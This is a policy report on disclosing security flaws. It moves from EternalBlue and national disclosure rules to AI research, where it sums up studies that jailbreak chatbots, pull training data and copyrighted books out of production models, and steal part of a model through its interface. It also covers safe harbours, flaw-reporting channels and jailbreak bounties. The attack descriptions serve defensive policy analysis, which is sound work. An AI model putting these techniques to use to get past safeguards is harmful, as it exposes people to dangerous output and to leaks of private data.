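EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing, is the best-known case of a government keeping a flaw secret and losing control of it. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained it along with other NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. On 12 May a worm called WannaCry used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, encrypting their files and demanding payment. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The US and British governments blamed North Korea.

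If the NSA had reported the flaw when it began using it, WannaCry's victims would have had about five years to install a patch, rather than 59 days. The NSA's defenders could still say, as Culp had said of the worms of 2001, that victims should have installed the patch in the time they had. Besides the risk that others would rediscover the flaw, the agency faced the risk that someone would steal its tools, which would give the thief a finished exploit as well as knowledge of the flaw. Such thefts have continued. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former executive at a US defence contractor, pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight exploit components and selling them to a Russian broker.

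In November 2017, the White House published a new charter, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), under which agencies should disclose flaws unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using them. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) linked the charter to demands for openness after the Shadow Brokers leak. The board includes the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense, as well as the CIA, the budget office and the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, runs the secretariat.

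The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find and exploit the flaw, how much damage that would do, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these against the flaw's value to spies, police and the military, and whether they could get the same result another way. It also considers the effects on American companies and on relations with allies. There is no formula for combining these factors. Moussouris doubts that officials can estimate the risk, because Microsoft found it hard to know which medical devices or bank machines contained its own code.

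Flaws that an agency buys under a secrecy agreement are exempt from the board's review, although the agency must report the purchase to the board's chair. Zero Day explained that sellers want such agreements when they plan to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers flaws that several buyers may hold at once, which are among the most dangerous to leave unpatched.

Officials used to say that the process led to disclosure more than 90% of the time. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gave the first count, 39 disclosures in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws that the board had previously kept. If the 29 were 90% of that year's new submissions, the board kept about three. At that rate, it would have taken more than three years to accumulate the ten older flaws.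 So either the board released an unusual number of old flaws in 2023 or it had been keeping more than the 90% figure suggests, and one year of data is not enough to tell which. No outsider knows how many of the 39 flaws vendors patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

### China's 48-hour rule

Since 1 September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report any vulnerability in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The same rules generally bar finders from publishing a vulnerability before the vendor has a remedy. Finders also may not release tools for exploiting it or give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the vendor. Much of this resembles Culp's proposals, but he wanted the details kept between finder and vendor, whereas China's rules require the state to be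 told before most vendors could have written a patch.

The ministry soon showed that it expected finders to report to it as well. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a vast number of programs, and, following the practice of coordinated disclosure, told the volunteers who maintained it. In December the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

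Evidence on what the state does with the reports is suggestive but indirect. In a 2023 Atlantic Council report, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares them with other bodies, including an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. This sharing lets intelligence officers read the reports. Microsoft reported in 2022 that hacking groups in China were using more zero-days, and thought the new rules were a likely reason. That increase is consistent with intelligence officers using the reports, but the groups may also have become better at finding flaws or bought more of them. Neither Cary and Del Rosso nor Microsoft traced a particular flaw from a vendor's report to an attack.

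### The EU's reporting deadlines

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report flaws in their products to the authorities, but only flaws they know attackers are exploiting.

| Deadline | Runs from | What the manufacturer sends |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Learning of the attacks | An early warning |
| 72 hours | Learning of the attacks | An assessment of the flaw, the attacks and what users can do |
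| 14 days | A patch or workaround becoming available | A final report |

For a severe security incident at the manufacturer, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the second notice. Manufacturers send all reports through a shared platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In late July, *Policy Pulse* reported that the platform was not yet running and that manufacturers had not been able to test it.

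The EU's first deadline is half as long as China's, but its rule covers far fewer flaws, all of them already known to at least one attacker. Early reporting can therefore help defenders with less loss of secrecy. More than fifty security experts still objected in a 2023 open letter. They warned that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies might steal or the agencies might use. They asked the EU to ban offensive use of the reports and to require them only after a remedy was available.

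Keeping copies of unpatched flaws in a central store increases the risk of leaks. Suppose 100 vendors each hold details of one unpatched flaw, and each has a 1% chance of a break-in during the year. On average, one flaw leaks. If every vendor also sends a copy to an agency with the same 1% chance of a break-in, the average rises to about two, and there is a 1% chance that all 100 leak at once. The agency is probably better guarded than the average vendor, but it is a much more attractive target. Reporting to it is worthwhile only if that prevents enough attacks to make up for the added risk, which is smaller if the agency deletes the details once a patch is out.

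### The American clearinghouse

The United States chose a voluntary scheme. Section 2(d) of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse has to check that reported flaws are real, set priorities for repairing them and distributing patches, and coordinate the search for flaws so that participants do not duplicate each other's work. The order sets no disclosure deadline and no limit on how long the government may hold a report.

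The White House (2026) announced the result, called Gold Eagle, in mid-July. Reports arrive through VINCE, the platform CERT/CC already used for coordination. At the launch, an official told reporters that Gold Eagle was accepting reports while its administrators were still building a way to pass them on without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The official also said the effort relied on a 2015 information-sharing law due to expire in September, and would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew it.

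Moussouris thought that a clearinghouse could help overworked volunteers by filtering out false and duplicate reports, but she doubted that CERT/CC had enough analysts. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she repeated the objection to central stores: "Why hack a thousand organizations when you can hit one bug jackpot?" She also pointed out that the scheme can coordinate only the people who join it. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for it and wanted the government to rebuild CISA instead, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

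### Recipients that both defend and attack

A vendor may be slow to patch a flaw, but it rarely gains from leaving its customers open to attack. An intelligence agency can gain a great deal from an unpatched flaw, even though it may also be responsible for protecting those customers. The NSA secures the US government's most sensitive systems and breaks into those of other countries. When both use Windows, the NSA cannot have Microsoft fix a flaw in the US systems without also fixing it in the foreign ones.

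There is a case for having one agency both break into networks and defend them. People who break in learn which flaws matter, and sometimes see that a rival is using one. The NSA does disclose some flaws. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious fault in the way Windows checks digital certificates, and let the company name it as the finder. But officials can show a president the intelligence gained by spying, and not the attacks that an early patch prevented. This probably favours keeping flaws secret, even when everyone on the board is acting in good faith.

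In 2013 a panel appointed by President Obama recommended that the NSA's defensive arm become a separate agency and that the government use zero-days only rarely and briefly. The NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive branches in 2016. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zero Day that the public still does not know how often the offensive agencies on the VEP board outvote the defensive ones.

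Gold Eagle creates the same conflict for reports that outsiders volunteer. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, helps run it. Section 2(d) lacks the safeguard that the experts had sought from the EU, a ban on using submitted flaws for attacks. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, expects most finders to keep reporting to the vendor first and to use the clearinghouse only when a flaw needs national coordination.

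## First attempts to carry security norms into AI research, 2018–2024

When AI researchers began to worry that others might misuse their work, they borrowed rules and arguments from computer security. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, and called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics of the delay used arguments from security too, saying that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them.

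In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, agreed that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. They warned against assuming the same of AI research without checking whether the same conditions held. They considered only how publication affects misuse. Research also brings economic and scientific benefits, so a paper that helps attackers somewhat more than defenders may still be worth publishing.

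### What decides who gains

Publishing a result does not help attackers who would have had the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it or by hearing it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "counterfactual possession". They reject the related excuse that another research group will soon publish the same result, because every group could say so and nobody would hold back. They argue that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That advice is sensible for a committee writing rules, but less useful to a researcher who knows that a rival is about to publish.

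Attackers also have to understand the work and be able to apply it. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without expensive equipment or rare skills. Even defensive research can help attackers, since fraudsters may learn how to get past a fraud detector by studying its design.

Publication most helps people of middling ability, because the best attackers do not need the paper and the worst cannot use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose that 1,000 people want to misuse a technique. Ten could invent it themselves, 90 more could build it from a paper, and another 500 could only run a finished program. Publishing just the paper helps 90 people, while publishing the program as well helps 590.

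Defenders, too, may already know about a danger or lack the means to act on a warning. How much a publication helps them also depends on how many people will then work on a defence, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard it is to get that defence to everyone who needs it. Swire's model rated how much disclosure helps each side, and these conditions partly explain the rating.

### The cheap patch behind security's norm

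Shevlane and Dafoe argue that most of the conditions favour publication for ordinary software. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves. So publishing after a short delay does little harm and helps defenders a great deal.

The argument for disclosure is much weaker when a flaw has no easy fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a large building could work out its master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in every affected building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case. A published design for a uranium centrifuge would have helped a country in the 1960s build a bomb, but it would not have helped anyone design a shelter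 against one.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that many misuses of AI exploit weaknesses that, like flaws in physical locks, are harder to fix than flaws in software. AI systems can imitate how people speak and write, so attackers can use them to exploit social habits, which are slow and difficult to change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases".

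The first attempts to carry security norms into AI research made software patching look easier than it is. The patch for Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, was slow to reach some sites, and Spectre's patches were not a complete fix. But an AI company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, which OpenSSL's volunteers could not do. How easy a flaw is to repair therefore depends more on whether one organisation can make the repair for everyone than on whether the product is AI.

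### A changed interface and a cloned voice

The argument works well for a weakness that Carlini, Paleka and colleagues found in the interfaces through which OpenAI and Google sell access to their models (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). A customer could use it to recover the secret numbers that make up one layer of a model. This cost less than $20 for two of OpenAI's older models, and the researchers estimated that it would cost about $2,000 for a version of GPT-3.5.

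Both companies responded by limiting customers' ability to combine two advanced settings in one request. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the attack was about ten times more expensive without the combination, so the $2,000 attack might now cost around $20,000. Customers did not have to install anything, but the limit also affected those with legitimate uses for the combination. Another team had found the same weakness at about the same time, so secrecy would probably not have lasted. This made publication an easy choice, especially since the stolen layer had no immediate practical use.

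Voice cloning is much harder to defend against. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive by phone. The fraud worked because people trust familiar voices, a habit they have good reasons to keep and no vendor can patch. Software that detects cloned voices might have to monitor private calls, would sometimes flag genuine callers, and would give fraudsters something to train their fakes against.

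A company can still get some protection by telling its staff to ring back on a known number before they send money, but every company and family has to adopt that rule separately. A public warning about voice fraud may persuade them to do so, whereas publishing the code for a better voice cloner does not help anyone follow the rule. This example supports Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts about releasing tools, but also shows that researchers can describe a danger without distributing the means to cause it. Culp and Schneier had reached much the same position on ready-made exploits in 2001.

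### The case for openness

In 2019, a University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that researchers could study the threat. The team published the code and at first gave the largest version only to researchers who asked for it, then released that version to everyone several months later. Rowan Zellers, a member of the team and one of the advocates of openness whom Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, argued that malicious people could easily build their own model and that defenders needed one in order to prepare.

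Grover's results gave some support to both sides. A model that writes fake articles can also help detect them. But a forger with a copy of the detector could use it to filter out the articles it catches. When the team filtered Grover's output this way, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them.

Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI for delaying a model's release, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that there were dangers but said that they made openness more necessary, as in security research. His later argument is better, though it depends on defenders being able to do something useful with the model.

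Two master's students at Brown University objected to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 by building and publishing their own version. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, compared OpenAI's delay of several months with security embargoes, which often last about a month. The replication was good evidence that withholding the model would not stop a capable team for long. The comparison with embargoes was weaker, because a vendor uses that month to write a patch, and no one was developing a similar fix for people's willingness to believe fake text.

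Shevlane and Dafoe replied that critics should count all potential attackers, not just the most capable. Many fraudsters could not copy a model unaided, even if a government might. Shevlane and Dafoe also noted that some of the most important defenders, such as Facebook, employed many AI researchers and were likely to make the relevant discoveries themselves. But smaller defenders have no such staff and may need the publication as much as fraudsters do.

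Researchers who attacked AI products later made a stronger case for openness. Carlini and colleagues argued that the vulnerability they found existed whether or not they reported it, and that malicious people would probably find it too. Schneier had given Culp the same answer. The argument fits a weakness in a product that a vendor can change, but it does little to justify releasing a new voice cloner, because the researcher creates the tool that attackers would use.

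### Notice before publication

By 2023 academic researchers were finding flaws in chatbots that millions of people used, and several teams warned the vendors before publishing. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues) presented an automated way to jailbreak several companies' chatbots. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that ChatGPT could reveal passages from the text OpenAI had trained it on, sometimes including personal contact details. The table compares how these two teams and a third, Carlini's, handled disclosure.

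| | Zou and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who was told** | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | OpenAI, and the developers of the open models they tested | Every service they knew to be vulnerable, including OpenAI and Google, and several others |
| **Waiting period** | A few days, in July 2023 | 90 days, from 30 August to 28 November 2023 | About 90 days, from December 2023 to March 2024 |
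| **Vendor's change** | Blocked the published jailbreaks | Blocked the type of request used | Restricted a combination of settings |
| **Left out of the paper** | Some working jailbreaks | Nothing needed to repeat the attack | The sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models |

Zou's team gave by far the shortest notice. Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that the team told the three companies earlier in the week of publication. That gave the companies enough time to block particular examples, which all three did, according to WIRED. But Zico Kolter, a team member, then sent the magazine new jailbreaks that worked on ChatGPT.

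Holding back some of the jailbreaks protected very little, since Zou and colleagues had published the method and code for making more. They defended publishing these by saying that the techniques were simple, that similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and that any determined group could find them. They also thought the added harm was small "for the time being", because handwritten jailbreaks were already common, but they expected the risk to grow as companies let language models act on their own.

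A longer embargo would have given the companies more time to build filters, but probably not to remove the weakness. Researchers had tried and failed for nearly a decade to stop similar attacks on image-recognition systems. Publication did attract more people to the problem. In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues later described a "gold rush" of research into both jailbreaking and defence. They had an interest in saying so, and the growth in jailbreaking research may have helped attackers too.

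### A blocked request and a remaining flaw

Nasr's team followed security practice more closely. In an accompanying post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, they wrote that Milad Nasr noticed the chatbot's odd behaviour on 11 July 2023, but that they did not recognise the output as training data until 31 July. They sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August and published 90 days later.

Part of what the embargo covered was already public. In early August several other people independently discovered the same odd behaviour, and at least one described it on Twitter. They did not realise that ChatGPT was reproducing its training data, but anyone who checked the output against old web pages could have worked this out before OpenAI received the draft.

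By the time the paper appeared, OpenAI was blocking the request. A reporter who tried it received a refusal, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reported that the request still produced random text on Azure, the Microsoft cloud service that also sold access to the model. The reporter could not confirm that any of it came from the training data. If it did, Microsoft's customers were like phone users whose manufacturer has not yet passed on a supplier's patch.

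Nasr's team wrote that blocking the request stopped one exploit but did not repair the underlying vulnerability, which was that the model memorised its training data and could be made to reveal it. They compared the block to a filter that rejects one dangerous command to a badly written database but leaves an attacker free to look for another. A fuller repair would mean retraining the model so that it memorised less.

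Their caution proved justified. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported two attacks that together recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) called it well established that some leading models memorise enormous amounts of copyrighted text. Cooper had worked on several of these studies and so was not a neutral judge, but also criticised another team in the same note for exaggerating memorisation by counting matches as short as five words.

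### Permission from the vendor

Carlini's team had the closest cooperation with a vendor. The team included employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and it obtained OpenAI's permission before extracting anything from the company's models. OpenAI confirmed the results were correct, and the team then deleted the data. At OpenAI's request, the team withheld the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models, but it published the sizes of three older models that OpenAI had already retired.

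In a post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team wrote that Google changed its interface after the 90-day period and that OpenAI followed on 3 March. Anthropic had never offered one of the two settings the attack required, so its models were not vulnerable. The attack remained possible at OpenAI and Google but cost more. Removing the weakness entirely would have meant withdrawing a useful setting or altering the models. Making the attack more expensive was probably enough, because the flaw exposed so little.

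Companies could be less responsive to finders without such connections. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, told OpenAI in April 2023 about a flaw that could leak users' conversations, and sent more details in November. When he got no response, he went public, and OpenAI then partly fixed the flaw, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw*. Vendors treated independent finders much the same way in the 1990s.

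In December 2023 the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports software flaws, told OpenAI about a way to bypass ChatGPT's restrictions on describing people in pictures. OpenAI had a bug bounty for ordinary software flaws, but this one was in the model's behaviour. OpenAI replied the same day that the bounty did not cover this type of flaw, but that it would pass the report on. The next day the Initiative told OpenAI it would publish the flaw as a zero-day. AI companies have since changed how they receive such reports.

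### Ninety days for a model

Nasr's and Carlini's teams both called 90 days the standard disclosure period. Project Zero had done much to establish that period for programmers repairing code, but it suits AI models less well. Companies blocked Zou's published jailbreaks within days or weeks, so 90 days is more than enough time to add a filter. It may be far too short to retrain a model, and nobody knows how long it would take to find a general defence against jailbreaks.

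Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) later gave four companies the same 90-day notice before publishing *Extracting books from production language models*. On 9 September 2025, they told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI that they had extracted copyrighted books from the companies' models. In one run they recovered almost all of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though most of their experiments recovered a tenth of a book or less. All the companies except xAI acknowledged the report. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat app by late November, possibly as a routine retirement. The method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended on 9 December, and Ahmed and colleagues published the following month.

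## Channels for reporting jailbreaks and other AI flaws, 2024–2026

When the Zero Day Initiative reported a way around ChatGPT's restrictions in December 2023, OpenAI replied that its bug bounty did not cover that type of flaw. Much of coordinated disclosure did not cover it either. The CVE catalogue defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage its confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means reading its secrets, altering its data or shutting it down. Getting a chatbot to explain how to make a poison does none of these. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers tried to build channels for such reports, and a few developers opened their own.

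### From vulnerabilities to flaws

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed replacing "vulnerability" with the broader term "flaw", which they defined as any unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of a model's design. This includes jailbreaks, as well as unfair treatment of one group of people by a model whose developer has advertised it as unbiased.

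It is hard to decide which reports describe a flaw. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is almost useless to the vendor, while a report of an easy, repeatable way past the filter is valuable. Between these extremes, somebody has to judge whether a set of errors is worse than the normal error rate, a statistical question that seldom arises with ordinary software. Security institutions had little practice at this. Cattell and colleagues found only two CVE entries for machine-learning systems. In 2019, researchers found a way to fool Cylance's malware detector. CERT/CC published a note about it, but the flaw never received a CVE number.

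The definition also depends on what the developer says the model is for. Cattell and colleagues wanted developers to state this in the model card, a document that describes a model and its intended uses. Because a developer could avoid criticism by describing those uses very narrowly, the researchers also proposed a procedure for adding common uses that the developer had not listed. An independent panel would settle disputes. Without one, a developer could dismiss a valid report by saying the errors were within the normal range, and a finder could damage a good system's reputation with a few selected failures.

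In security, MITRE similarly hears appeals over disputed CVE entries. But a panel can usually settle an argument about software by running the exploit. Cattell and colleagues conceded that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a report of bias is legitimate, and a panel would often have the same problem.

### Protection for people who test models

Testing a chatbot's safeguards usually requires breaking the company's rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. Most of these companies' terms of service prohibited jailbreaking and allowed the company to close a tester's account or go to court.

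Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most details to protect them. They did describe an artist who had investigated whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Four of the companies had bug bounties and some had safe harbours, but these covered ordinary security flaws such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

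The proposal asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue good-faith researchers under the main US anti-hacking law or under the copyright law that had worried Niels Ferguson in 2001. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts, or would restore them after an appeal. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

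One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answered that the protection would depend on conduct, which a court or company could examine afterwards, and that someone who had misused a model would not qualify. This is a good answer for lawsuits, which come after the event, but a weaker one for decisions about suspending accounts, because a company that sees a stream of questions about pathogens has to decide at once whether to cut the user off. For this reason they suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse.

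The safe harbour proposal's evidence that fear was holding back research came mostly from conversations among its authors and their colleagues. The authors acknowledged that this left out people whom the rules had deterred altogether, and that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Still, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. OpenAI had already extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft.

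Legal protection has since grown piecemeal. The US Justice Department had said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, pointed out that this does not necessarily cover all AI research. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published a safe harbour for companies to adopt. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support the researcher if somebody else does. Adoption is voluntary, and the safe harbour doesn't protect researchers who test the products of companies that haven't adopted it.

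### One jailbreak, many developers

A finder with legal protection still has to work out whom to tell. The jailbreaks that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 worked on several companies' chatbots, and many other AI flaws also affect more than one company's systems. A developer that receives a report can protect its own users, but its competitors will not know they have the same problem.

In 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 authors from AI research, security, law and policy, proposed a coordinated system for reporting AI flaws. Two of them, Longpre and Appel, summarised it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Anyone who found a flaw would fill in a standard report naming the system, the time, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violated. Developers would offer legal protection and pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security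 flaws. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected, including model developers, companies that build products on the models, and government agencies. It would also set the date for public disclosure and handle requests for extensions, much as CERT/CC does for software.

The standard report would include how often the flaw appears, because a model may give different answers to the same request. If a jailbreak works on one attempt in 50, a developer who tries it ten times will probably see it fail every time, but an attacker who tries it 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^100). If the finder reports only that the jailbreak worked, the developer can easily close the case after failing to reproduce it.

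*Policy Pulse* took a similar view in May 2026, calling universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". A coordination centre would run the usual risk of leaks, which grows with the number of recipients. That risk is probably worth taking for a jailbreak that unlocks dangerous help from a dozen models, since leaving eleven of the developers uninformed would protect people only by luck, but it is harder to justify for a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear.

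### What 264 vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, checked how many companies would accept a report. They listed 264 vendors from nine categories of AI product compiled by Gartner, a market research company, to avoid relying on companies' own claims to be selling AI. They then searched each vendor's website, the main bounty platforms and a directory of security contacts.

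A review of 264 vendors found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%). The other 168 had a policy or at least a contact address, but only 48 vendors (18% of the 264) mentioned AI flaws. About half of the companies that supply models mentioned AI flaws, and only 8% had no channel. Among vendors of data science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel, although those products are often harder for attackers to reach than a public chatbot.

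Piao and colleagues also counted how policies treated particular kinds of flaw:

| Flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Extracting a model's secret contents | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
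| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were most willing to accept reports of flaws that exposed customers' data or the vendors' own property. The 27% acceptance rate that Piao and colleagues gave for jailbreaks represents three of eleven policies, so it is weak evidence about the other vendors, most of which did not mention jailbreaks. The survey also could not cover invitation-only programmes, where some developers receive their most serious reports.

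Piao and colleagues examined a public database of 1,130 AI incidents. Among those involving vendors whose policies mentioned AI, most concerned unsafe content, while vendors' policies concentrated on technical attacks. Journalists and members of the public supply many of the incidents, so the database probably favours harms that make good stories. Even so, a reporting system that works best for reports of stolen model secrets serves vendors better than the public.

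Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Some saw no demonstrable security impact or regarded the behaviour as normal for a language model. Meta's policy cited problems that nobody could reproduce consistently, and OpenAI's cited problems that the company could not fix directly. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible".

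Google's point about the user's session makes sense for ordinary security, where the main concern is one person attacking another's account. It does not apply to a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon, because the likely victims are outside the session and may never have used the product. Google's point about feasibility is more serious, and depends on what counts as fixing a jailbreak.

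### How fixing a jailbreak differs from patching

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for everybody at once, without waiting for users to install a patch. Attackers also learn less from this change than from a software patch, because they do not have copies of the old and new versions to compare. They can still send requests and see which ones the model now refuses.

A developer's fix for a jailbreak is usually less complete than a software patch. The Heartbleed patch stopped the attack in every form. A developer can add a filter that recognises a reported jailbreak, but the model can still produce the dangerous answer if someone finds another way to ask. OpenAI had the same problem when it blocked the request that revealed ChatGPT's training data. A filter broad enough to catch every variant may also block legitimate questions from biologists or security engineers.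 Retraining the model may fix more of the weakness, but takes longer and can alter other behaviour.

Blocking techniques one by one can still make attacks slower. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a way past the safeguards of every system it examined. But according to Computer Weekly, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. That delay will discourage casual users but may not deter a determined group, so it falls short of a software patch, which is meant to close the vulnerability.

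It is hard to confirm that a jailbreak has been fixed. If a reported technique still worked on 3% of attempts after a developer added a filter, there would be about a 5% chance that 100 test attempts would all fail (0.97^100). Outsiders have even less evidence, because developers often change hosted models without telling users which version they are using. Once a flaw no longer appears, the person who found it may be unable to prove that it existed.

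When a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without the developer. The developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the old one. *Policy Pulse* warned that reporting programmes would also have to deal with modified copies that the original developer does not control.

With most software, a flaw endangers the person who needs to install the patch, so a warning gives them a reason to install it. But someone who wants an open-weight model's help to build a weapon has good reason to keep the vulnerable copy. Publishing a jailbreak for such a model may still help researchers and companies that build on it, but it mostly lacks the usual benefit of disclosure, which is that the machines at risk get repaired. Longpre and colleagues noted in their safe harbour proposal that public weights do let researchers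 test a model on their own computers, where no company can close their account.

### Britain's advice on bypass programmes

In September 2025 the AI Security Institute published *From bugs to bypasses*, in which it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considered how far vulnerability disclosure practice could help with AI safeguards. They distinguished "bypass bounty programmes", which pay for jailbreaks, from "bypass disclosure programmes", which take reports. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched bounties. The two agencies thought such schemes could help keep safeguards effective after a model's release and encourage responsible reporting.

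Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that a developer should define the scope of its disclosure programme clearly, deal with the weaknesses it can find itself before opening the programme, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. For example, a finder might send a conversation's unique number instead of copying out the conversation.

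The agencies also warned that sorting and managing reports can take a great deal of work, and that having a programme does not by itself make a model safer. Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that they wanted developers to have mature security management first, because staff might otherwise mishandle the reports. This is sensible advice, but a reluctant developer could use it as an excuse to delay. A company without good procedures will still receive reports of jailbreaks or read about them on social media, and it could start with a monitored address, which takes few resources.

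The agencies raised the hardest questions without answering them: how to judge a jailbreak's severity without knowing where a customer will use the model, how developers should cooperate on attacks that work on several models, and how public a programme should be. OpenAI and Anthropic already required secrecy about their most dangerous category of jailbreak.

### The secrecy terms of the jailbreak bounties

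In May 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offered up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that drew detailed information about biological threats from its best-protected models. Accepted applicants received free access to a model for testing and a set of harmful questions that a successful jailbreak had to make the model answer. They first had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They could say that the programme existed and that they were taking part, but they could not reveal any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's consent.

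OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got the model to answer all five of the programme's biological safety questions, and put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under an NDA. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000, but still required an NDA.

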